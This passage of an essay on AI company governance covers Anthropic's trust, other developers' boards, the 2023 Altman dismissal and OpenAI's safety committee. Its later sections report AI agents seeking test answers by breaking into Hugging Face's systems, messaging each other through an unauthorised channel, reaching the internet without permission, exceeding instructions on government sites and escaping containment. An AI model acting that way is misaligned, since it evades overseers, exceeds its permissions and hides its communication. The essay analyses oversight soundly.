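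The trustees' own expertise also lies mostly outside AI research. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, comes from global health, and Richard Fontaine has a background in national security. According to Anthropic, the trust later appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Christiano was one of the first trustees but left in 2024 to work for the government. The trustees can hire advisers, and their main job is to choose good directors, so they may not need to understand every test. But trustees who cannot judge a safety report themselves must rely on someone who can, and the company employs many of the people best qualified to help.

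The trustees choose their own successors, so management does not control these appointments, but trustees can still have ties to the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and later stepped down to join the company, as Anthropic announced. Nothing suggests that he was lenient as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce this concern.

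### Doubts about the trust, and Anthropic's reply

Critics have mainly questioned whether shareholders could take the trust's power away. Anthropic acknowledges in its description of the trust that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' agreement. How much this matters depends on the size of the supermajority and on who holds the voting shares. Under a hypothetical 85% threshold, investors could not abolish the trust alone if founders and employees committed to it held 20% of the votes, but they could if that group held only 10%. People who have studied the company's incorporation documents have also asked whether an agreement among shareholders could control how the trust votes its special shares.

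Anthropic replies that the trust is an experiment and the company needs a way to correct mistakes in its design. It also set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gains power, so that the trust becomes harder to change as more depends on it. Some kind of amendment rule is reasonable, since a trust that nobody could change might do lasting damage if its trustees behaved badly. But this doesn't show how easily the current shareholders could use the rule.

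A stock market listing would make that question more important. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of the documents needed to go public. Outside shareholders might care less about the trust than the company's early backers do, and Axios suggested that some investors could value the shares lower because of the company's public purpose. But Anthropic would have to explain the voting rights attached to the shares it sells to the public, which should make it easier to judge how much power the trust has.

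The trust and the board also have a role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more dangerous models require. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and an executive called the responsible scaling officer decided whether each model's safeguards were good enough, and had to share their decision with the board and the trust. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust.

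Anthropic later reorganised the policy around regular reports on the risks its models pose. *The Filing*, by the anonymous blogger thesythesis.ai, says the trust can ask for an outside review of these reports. If so, this may be one of the trust's most useful powers, because trustees with little technical knowledge could get an opinion from someone who does not work for the company.

### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

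The other large developers have more ordinary boards. Their published safety policies from 2025 assign decisions about dangerous models to people inside the companies.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Under DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve a plan when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and a longtime researcher on the risks of advanced AI, led that council. DeepMind's experts therefore had a formal part in the decision, but as employees rather than independent directors. Alphabet's board also had considerable technical knowledge. Its chair in 2025 was John Hennessy, a prominent computer scientist, and its members included the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. General knowledge of computing should help directors follow an explanation of how an AI model might cause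 a catastrophe, but it is not expertise in that subject.

At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require stronger safeguards. Microsoft left decisions about the most dangerous models to its executive officers or their delegates, while a board committee on environmental, social and public policy oversaw the responsible use of AI. Elon Musk's xAI planned to make someone responsible for each major risk. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, absorbed xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's directors now oversee AI as well as rockets and satellites.

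The table compares the six developers. The entries on who decides come from policies dated 2025, and companies revise these often.

| Developer | Who normally decides on a dangerous model | Who oversees them | Who chooses the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | SSC, which can halt a release, and the board | The Foundation's directors |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board, with advice from the trust | Shareholders and the trust |
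| Google DeepMind | Internal councils and executives | Alphabet's board | Shareholders, with most votes held by Page and Brin |
| Meta | A leadership team | Meta's board | Shareholders, with most votes held by Mark Zuckerberg |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Microsoft's board and its policy committee | Shareholders, none with control |
| xAI | Executives | SpaceX's board | Shareholders, with most votes held by Musk |

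Voting control, shown in the last column, may matter more than the directors' expertise. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and also controls most of the votes that elect its board. If a safety expert persuaded a majority of the board to block a model, the decision would be legally valid. But if Zuckerberg wanted to release the model, he could replace those directors and ask the new board to reverse the decision. Musk has similar power at SpaceX, as do Page and Brin at Alphabet, although neither of them is its chief executive. Microsoft has no such shareholder, so its directors could overrule their chief executive with less fear of losing their seats.

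Controlling shareholders can also protect a cautious board. If Page and Brin wanted Alphabet to delay a dangerous model, they could resist investors who demanded a quick release. The directors of a company with scattered shareholders might find that difficult. Safety at a company like Alphabet depends heavily on the controlling shareholders' judgement, so an expert director has influence mainly by persuading them.

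It is much harder to tell whether any of these boards, or Anthropic's board and trust, has changed a safety decision. Appointing a director is a documented use of the trust's power, but it doesn't show that any model was delayed or released with better safeguards. Boards rarely publish what they discuss. In 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether his own committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The public learned that the committee had formally requested two delays only the following year, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. The lack of disclosures from the other companies is therefore weak evidence that their directors have done nothing, and no reason to assume they have done much.

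### What the law requires of boards

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance practices that implement it, but it doesn't require them to make a particular director responsible. Large developers must also let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A chief executive therefore can't lawfully keep such a warning from the board, though the rule helps only if employees trust the system enough to use it.

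The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places more demands on directors. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define who oversees the most serious risks, for example a board committee or another independent body, and to make particular executives responsible for managing those risks. Meta refused to sign the code, while xAI signed only that chapter.

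OpenAI's arrangements show how a company can satisfy such rules without relying on its best-known experts. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published that May to meet the Californian and European requirements, makes the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing serious risks for EU purposes. The SSC and the Irish board both receive important changes to the framework for review. But the Irish directors serve a subsidiary, and OpenAI makes its main decisions about training and release elsewhere. Unless they have good access to the American safety teams, they may know less about the models than anyone else in the chain of oversight.

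The same framework does not specify who makes the final decision to release a model and refers readers to the older Preparedness Framework instead. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised that older document to reflect the new structure or the SSC's confirmed power to halt a release. Not For Private Gain considers the newer framework a weaker version of the older one and worries that only the newer one carries legal penalties in California. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and in August 2026 it announced plans to update the document.

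Neither California law nor the European code requires an AI developer to have a director who understands AI. A large American bank, by contrast, must have someone with risk management experience on its risk committee.

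## What did the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman show?

In November 2023, OpenAI had directors who understood AI, although no law required it to. They used a board's greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. The directors had only a board's ordinary legal powers, because OpenAI had not yet created its Safety and Security Committee or made its agreements with the attorneys general.

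### Six directors and four votes

The board of the OpenAI nonprofit had six members. Three of them, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. Brockman, the board's chair and the company's president, had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the world's best-known AI researchers. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no shares in the company.

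Sutskever knew the technology as well as anyone, and Toner had studied how governments and companies might control it. Neither had run a safety system in a large industrial company.

On November 16, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document dismissing Altman, as Field recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors act in writing, without a meeting or a warning. Three other directors had left the board earlier that year. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and the four would have needed one more vote.

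Much of the evidence against Altman came from his executives. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, gave Sutskever screenshots and records of messages, and he wrote a 52-page memo for the board. Toner testified that the two executives' concerns had added significantly to the board's own. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

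An independent director with Sutskever's knowledge might have acted sooner, because Altman would not have been their boss, but they would probably have seen much less of the evidence. Sutskever may also have had a personal grievance, since Altman had reportedly reduced his role that October.

### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of his dismissal on a video call on Friday, November 17, minutes before the public announcement. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI that year, had about a minute's notice. The board said in the announcement that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It named Murati as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

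Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and the directors negotiated with him. But on Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. They also said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one.

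Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and Nadella offered jobs there to all of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, saying he had never intended to harm OpenAI.

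On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chair, the economist Lawrence Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats then, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 with three new directors, who had led the Gates Foundation, Sony's legal department and the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra. The new board had no one with a career in AI research or AI policy until Zico Kolter joined that August. The old board had used its strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and most of the company's expert directors lost their seats as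 a result.

### What the directors had been told

The public learned much more about the directors' reasons in spring 2026, when several of them testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, Toner said the board had found out about ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed. McCauley described three kinds of concern: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior executives. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

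Some of the disputes had little to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

Others were directly about safety. According to the same account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, the model OpenAI was about to release. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Comparing a claim with a committee's records takes no technical skill, but a director who knows what such a committee is for is more likely to ask for the records.

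False or missing information about a review may have been especially harmful because the directors could not easily judge a model's safety for themselves. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reported Toner's view that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. A chemical engineer on a board can ask whether a tank passed a standard pressure test. OpenAI's directors had no such test to ask about, so they depended more on knowing whether the right people had examined a model and what they had concluded.

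### Two disputes over safety reviews

Two further complaints, about different events, involve OpenAI's deployment safety board. This internal body reviewed models before release and is separate from the board of directors.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India, in a new version of its Bing search engine, before the safety board had approved the model. Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft denied this at first but admitted it after a whistleblower's report and questions from the press. The complaint against Altman is that he didn't tell OpenAI's directors about the test.

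The other dispute is about Murati's testimony that Altman falsely told her a new model had legal clearance to skip the safety board. According to Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model.

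Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. He alleged that Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they disagree about whether it was reviewed. Murati's account is the better evidence because she was involved and spoke under oath, while the judge told the jury that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts.

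| | Test in India | Claim about legal clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | A GPT model, possibly GPT-4 Turbo |
| Complaint about Altman | He did not tell the directors | He gave Murati false information |
| Did the safety board review the model first? | No | Yes, according to Murati |

The test in India was the more serious failure of OpenAI's safety controls, because people used a model that the safety board had not approved. In the other case the controls worked, but only because an executive doubted what the chief executive told her and checked it. The directors probably could not have discovered either problem without help from someone inside one of the two companies.

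### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. He accepted that trust had broken down, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" under cross-examination.

Murati's testimony partly supports him. She said that her criticism was entirely about management, and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the dismissal. She had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. A person can consistently think that a chief executive has lied and that firing him would do more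 harm than keeping him. But the directors could not count on Murati, their main source of evidence, to support the dismissal.

WilmerHale, a law firm hired by a committee of the new board, conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, they found that the old board's announcement had accurately described its reasons, and that the board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted in haste, without conducting a full inquiry, warning key people or letting Altman respond.

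WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Some coverage, including Good Morning America's, went further and reported that the removal had not been warranted. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it, so WilmerHale did not find that the directors were wrong. Taylor told reporters that the firm had found the directors acted in good faith, according to Indiana's Daily Journal.

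WilmerHale's review is some of the best evidence on the crisis because the firm had access to both sides and to internal documents. But the firm was hired by a committee of a board that owed its position to the agreement to bring Altman back. OpenAI also released only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers decided that a dispute over safety approvals was a matter of trust and not of product safety.

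### What the verdict decided

The trial did not settle who was right about Altman's dismissal. Musk had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

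The court therefore never had to decide whether Altman misled the directors, whether OpenAI skipped a safety review, or whether the directors were right to dismiss him. The verdict isn't evidence either way on these questions. The sworn testimony is still useful, but Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI, and his lawyers chose which parts of the former directors' accounts to emphasise. OpenAI's lawyers similarly called Kolter to dispute that the company put profit before safety, although he joined the board after these events.

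### Was the dismissal about safety?

The simplest reading is that the directors dismissed Altman because they didn't believe him, and that safety had little to do with it. The board's announcement, the WilmerHale review and Murati's testimony all support this. None of the four directors seems to have been trying to stop a particular model. OpenAI delayed the launch of a store for customised chatbots because of the upheaval, not at the directors' request.

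But candour and safety are hard to separate here because much of the disputed information was about safety. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether the board was really overseeing the business when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. A director who distrusts a chief executive's reports on current models can reasonably worry about how he will report on more dangerous ones. So the directors may have acted partly to protect safety, even if WilmerHale is right that no product prompted the dismissal.

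David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, took a similar view. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe. A lawyer for Microsoft objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he didn't need that knowledge to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities.

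If he is right, the directors needed little technical expertise for their most important decision, since any competent director can conclude that a chief executive is unreliable. Expertise would have been more useful earlier, in setting up ways to learn about safety without relying on Altman. The board could have told the deployment safety board to send its decisions straight to the directors, or required a signed copy of each approval before a launch. Either rule would probably have exposed the discrepancy over the three GPT-4 enhancements sooner. Both would have been much easier to defend in public than a sudden dismissal. If Altman had resisted them, the directors could have cited a specific refusal.

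The crisis led the new board to announce several changes in March 2024, including an anonymous whistleblower hotline, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and additional committees. A hotline gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive. The old directors had left by then, but they can take some credit for the changes, which followed the investigation they had caused.

### Why legal power was not enough

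The board's formal power was limited but not useless against employees and investors. The dismissal took effect at once, no court overturned it, and investors could not vote the directors out, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. The directors lost because the people who built OpenAI's models could all leave together, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Few hazardous companies depend so heavily on particular employees. If a coal company's directors dismiss its chief executive, the company still has its coal, and a successor can hire other miners. Massey's independent directors could tell a potential buyer that they would decide whether to sell, whatever Don Blankenship thought. OpenAI also needed huge amounts of computing power, which Microsoft supplied. Its directors had legal control of the company, but not of the staff or computers it needed to operate.

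Microsoft's offer may also have made the threat of mass resignations harder for the directors to ignore. During the negotiations, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just didn't want him in charge of AGI. If her description of their view was accurate, resignations alone might not have moved them, because a company with no staff could not build dangerous AI. But the employees were threatening to join Altman at Microsoft, where he would have led much the same research with many of the same people, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no authority over it. If the directors had held out, they could have lost the company and still failed to keep Altman from leading AGI research.

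The letter is weak evidence of what employees thought about Altman's honesty. Many had a lot of money at stake, because his removal threatened a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an employee owned shares worth $1 million and thought the company had a 60% chance of collapsing without Altman and a 10% chance with him. His return would be worth $500,000 to that employee on average, whether or not he had misled the board.

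Others signed out of concern for safety. Campbell told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be less committed to AI safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. So even an employee who shared some of the directors' concerns could oppose them.

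Sutskever's technical reputation did not win over the staff, although he was the chief scientist and had worked with many of them for years. Technical authority may help an expert director persuade colleagues that a model is dangerous, but it does much less to reassure them that their employer will survive.

### Could better preparation have changed the outcome?

The directors also made avoidable mistakes. They appointed Murati before making sure she would defend their decision, and replaced her two days later. They gave no examples of what Altman had done, so employees had to guess. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. In their letter, staff criticised how the board had carried out the dismissal and specifically objected to its decision to replace Murati.

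According to Toner, Murati was willing to serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati was best placed to do this, since her own complaints had helped persuade the directors. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But Murati had wanted Altman to stay. The directors seem to have assumed that an executive who documented Altman's faults would support removing him, and they could have asked her before they voted.

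The board had some reason for secrecy. Altman was well connected and quickly rallied employees and investors once he knew. A longer inquiry, or a chance for him to respond, might have let him rally them before the vote. A detailed public explanation could also have exposed the executives who had spoken to the board in confidence. But the directors could have prepared a fuller statement without naming anyone, and briefed Microsoft a few hours before the announcement.

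A fuller explanation alone might not have been enough. Sutskever knew the evidence against Altman better than almost anyone, and he still signed the letter. To keep people like him and Campbell on its side, the board needed a credible plan for OpenAI's survival, with a chief executive the staff would follow and some assurance that Microsoft would keep supplying computing power. Microsoft might have refused no matter what the board did. In that case, a better-prepared board could have won better terms, such as keeping Toner as a director, but probably could not have made the dismissal last.

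The directors were vulnerable because OpenAI depended on its staff and on Microsoft, and the board's poor preparation helps explain why it lost so quickly. A safety specialist is unlikely to know how to replace a chief executive, so a board that may need to do so should also include someone who has done it. Even a specialist without that experience can ask, before voting, who will take over immediately and whether that person has agreed to defend the decision.

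## Has OpenAI's safety committee changed what the company does?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), formed after the board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, has delayed models, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit on May 12, 2026. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice. On many other occasions, it had asked for more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites the trial transcript.

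This is the best public evidence that expert directors at an AI company have changed a safety decision. A delayed release shows the committee's influence unless executives would have delayed the model anyway. They might have in the two formal cases, if their own staff were already worried. The committee's requests for data are harder to explain that way, because executives had not brought that data to the review.

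Kolter testified under oath, but he was a witness for OpenAI, which his committee oversees, and he was describing the committee's own work. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported the two formal requests, but they heard about them from his testimony in court, so their report confirms what he said but not that it was true. Not For Private Gain has more reason to doubt him because it opposed OpenAI's restructuring, but it accepts his account and lists OpenAI as complying with the condition that lets the committee halt releases.

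The public still does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or on what grounds. A request for a three-day delay to rerun a test would count the same as a request for a three-month delay to rebuild a safeguard. The grounds could also vary widely, because the committee's remit is broad. In a November 2025 interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The article's examples range from technology that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction to a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health.

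It would also help to know how many models the committee has reviewed. The Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study voted at least partly against the chief executive on about 3% of issues. Two formal requests would be a higher rate if the SSC had reviewed fewer than about 65 releases, which seems likely for a committee less than two years old. But directors who review only potentially dangerous products should object more often than directors who also approve routine matters such as leases and pensions.

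The lack of pushback may mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they didn't much mind. Their response to a request to postpone OpenAI's most important release of the year by three months would show which is true, but nobody has publicly reported such a request.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

Kolter's count ends in May, and OpenAI's most serious safety failures became public after that. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were looking for answers to a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents began leaving each other messages through an unauthorised channel on May 12, the day Kolter testified. The table combines details from OpenAI's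 *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Not For Private Gain.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using the message channel, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents were communicating |
| June 27 | Suspicious activity was coming from a hacking test | Responders advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
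| July 4–5 | Agents' activity had crashed an internal service | Staff repaired the service, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began to stop the tests, about a week after the break-in |

OpenAI's account suggests that important information never got from its staff to the executives who brief the committee. A committee that learns about safety mainly from executives is unlikely to find out what they don't know. OpenAI's committee may therefore have missed the information even if nobody lied to it, just as the refinery board in the earlier example can miss a dangerous pipe.

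Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know whether anyone told the SSC about these containment failures. If someone did, the committee either allowed the tests to continue or was unable to stop them. If nobody did, the committee still had no reliable way to learn that models were escaping, almost two years after it became independent. The second possibility fits OpenAI's account better, since even the leaders who responded to the outage had not understood what was happening.

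The committee's best-documented work, reviewing models before release, could not have caught this problem. OpenAI (2026) says the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never intended to release. Executives would therefore never have brought it to the committee for review. To learn of the problem in time, the committee would have needed a rule requiring staff to report every serious escape to it, whatever the model was for.

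Anthropic and Meta, neither of which has a committee with the SSC's powers, also discovered that their models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's committee did not prevent the same kind of accident at the company, and Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious of the three. Three companies are far too few to show whether such a committee reduces the risk, especially as they were testing different models in different ways.

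### What overseeing the review involved

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the break-in and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". A spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2026) three days later, when AI executives were demanding more details. OpenAI had also imposed strict controls that slowed its research, and wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on the controls and their effects. It planned to go over the completed review with the committee and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

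So executives kept the committee informed once the incident was public, but OpenAI did not credit the committee with any particular decision. Overseeing the review could mean that Kolter and his colleagues chose the investigators and insisted that OpenAI publish the results, or only that they read drafts.

OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, investigate the agents' behaviour, and they published their own report on the same day as the company. A demanding committee might well have asked for this, but the idea could just as easily have come from OpenAI's safety staff, who worked closely with METR.

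The committee was also awkwardly placed to oversee this review, because a complete review would have to cover what the committee itself knew in May and June and whether its own arrangements for hearing bad news had failed. In its August summary, OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in how staff responded to early signs and passed them on, but did not mention the committee.

OpenAI promised clearer rules on when staff must raise a concern, who can stop a training run or test, and who can approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Part-time directors can't act that quickly, so it makes sense for employees to decide. Approving a restart is less urgent and would suit a committee better, but OpenAI did not give its Safety and Security Committee that role in its summary.

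### The August pause

On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next major model, Astra, had critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

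The Preparedness Framework bans developing a Critical model without suitable safeguards, which is enough to explain why OpenAI slowed down. The company said it acted because of the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. It did not say that its Safety and Security Committee had asked for a pause.

The committee may still have influenced the pause. OpenAI's evidence about Astra was preliminary, and executives could have decided the model fell short of the threshold and carried on. They chose the more cautious interpretation, although it was expensive. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring alone needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If executives were cautious because they expected Kolter to object otherwise, the committee helped cause the pause without formally requesting it. But they might have acted the same way without a committee,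 because what happened in July had frightened them.

Ending a pause is also a safety decision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that many projects involving Astra were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, two days after the company had described it as still on hold. Someone must have judged that the safeguards were good enough. If the SSC had to approve that judgement, its power extends well beyond releases, but its influence over training may be slight if it heard about the restart afterwards.

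### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August there was also a dispute over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, whose members supply some of the committee's information. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI says the team remains.

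Kolter testified in May that the Preparedness team was one of the groups that make up OpenAI's safety work, and that its job was to deal with the Preparedness Framework. Musk's side had criticised OpenAI for closing two earlier safety teams, and Kolter answered that other teams were doing some of their research. Other teams could likewise continue some of the Preparedness team's work after a reorganisation. The committee needs to know whether someone still runs the tests, has enough time and computing power to run them properly, and can report an unwelcome result.

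A director with Kolter's training is well placed to check this, because he can compare the tests he receives after a reorganisation with those he received before. His position would be stronger if executives had to consult the SSC before reorganising the teams it depends on. It is not clear from public accounts of the dispute whether they consulted it in this case. OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced in July that they were leaving, so the committee may have been dealing with new people as well as new teams.

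### The release of Astra

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company said this meant stronger safeguards, and later released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

This was an obvious occasion for the committee to intervene. The Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI classified Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and was therefore improvising. The safeguards OpenAI described, which included isolated test environments, stricter limits on network access and more monitoring, may have been good. But a company that writes its standard while preparing a release has a reason to choose one that the model can meet.

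The SSC could have countered this by setting the standard itself, or by refusing to review Astra until OpenAI had finished revising the framework. Executives brief the committee before major releases, so its members probably saw Astra's test results. Their conclusions are not public, and the release itself doesn't show whether they demanded stronger safeguards before agreeing to it or found nothing to add.

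### Paul Christiano's appointment

The committee gained its second technical expert that month. In his September 9 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. A constant risk of 4% a year would add up to less than 12% over three years, so he evidently expects the annual risk to rise. He described the figures as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

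His main worry is that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research without human help, which could make progress very fast. Developers currently train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can. He thinks this could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they did, and that recent incidents show the danger is more than theoretical. In his view, neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that developers could do a lot on their own in the meantime, including slowing down where necessary.

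A new director rarely says in public that his organisation's products might lead to most people's deaths. Saying so may strengthen his position on the committee, because he would find it hard to quietly approve a careless release after publishing these estimates, and outsiders would probably take it as a warning if he resigned. Similarly, in China, investors, banks and regulators reacted to directors' public dissent even though it seldom changed the vote.

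Christiano added that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He was encouraged that the other committee members took the issues seriously, although he had only just joined and had seen little of their work. He wrote that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little of what his own committee does, so it does badly by that standard.

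### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 25, sixteen days after Christiano's statement. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites that summer. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI's incident report linked the pause instead to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on September 20.

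The September pause came after Christiano joined, but he may not have caused it. OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer, before he joined and after a similar incident, so the September pause is not a clear change in the company's behaviour. Many other people also wanted OpenAI to slow down. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition on pacing AI development that 394 of its employees signed. Condon adds that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown.

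A better test of the committee will be whether it helps decide when the pause ends. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again in future. If "we" means only executives, they can end a pause whenever they find it too costly. If it includes the SSC, two directors with no seat on the PBC's board have a say in when OpenAI's most valuable work restarts.

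Three days after the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, which the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) identified as GPT-6.1 Astra. The SSC has the power to order such a delay, but it may not have needed to, because safety staff could have recommended the delay and executives could have agreed. That would be a good outcome for safety. The staff could take some credit for it, and so could the committee if it had spent two years asking for better tests. But it would be wrong to count the delay as the committee's third intervention without evidence that the committee asked for it.

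### A letter from three dismissed researchers

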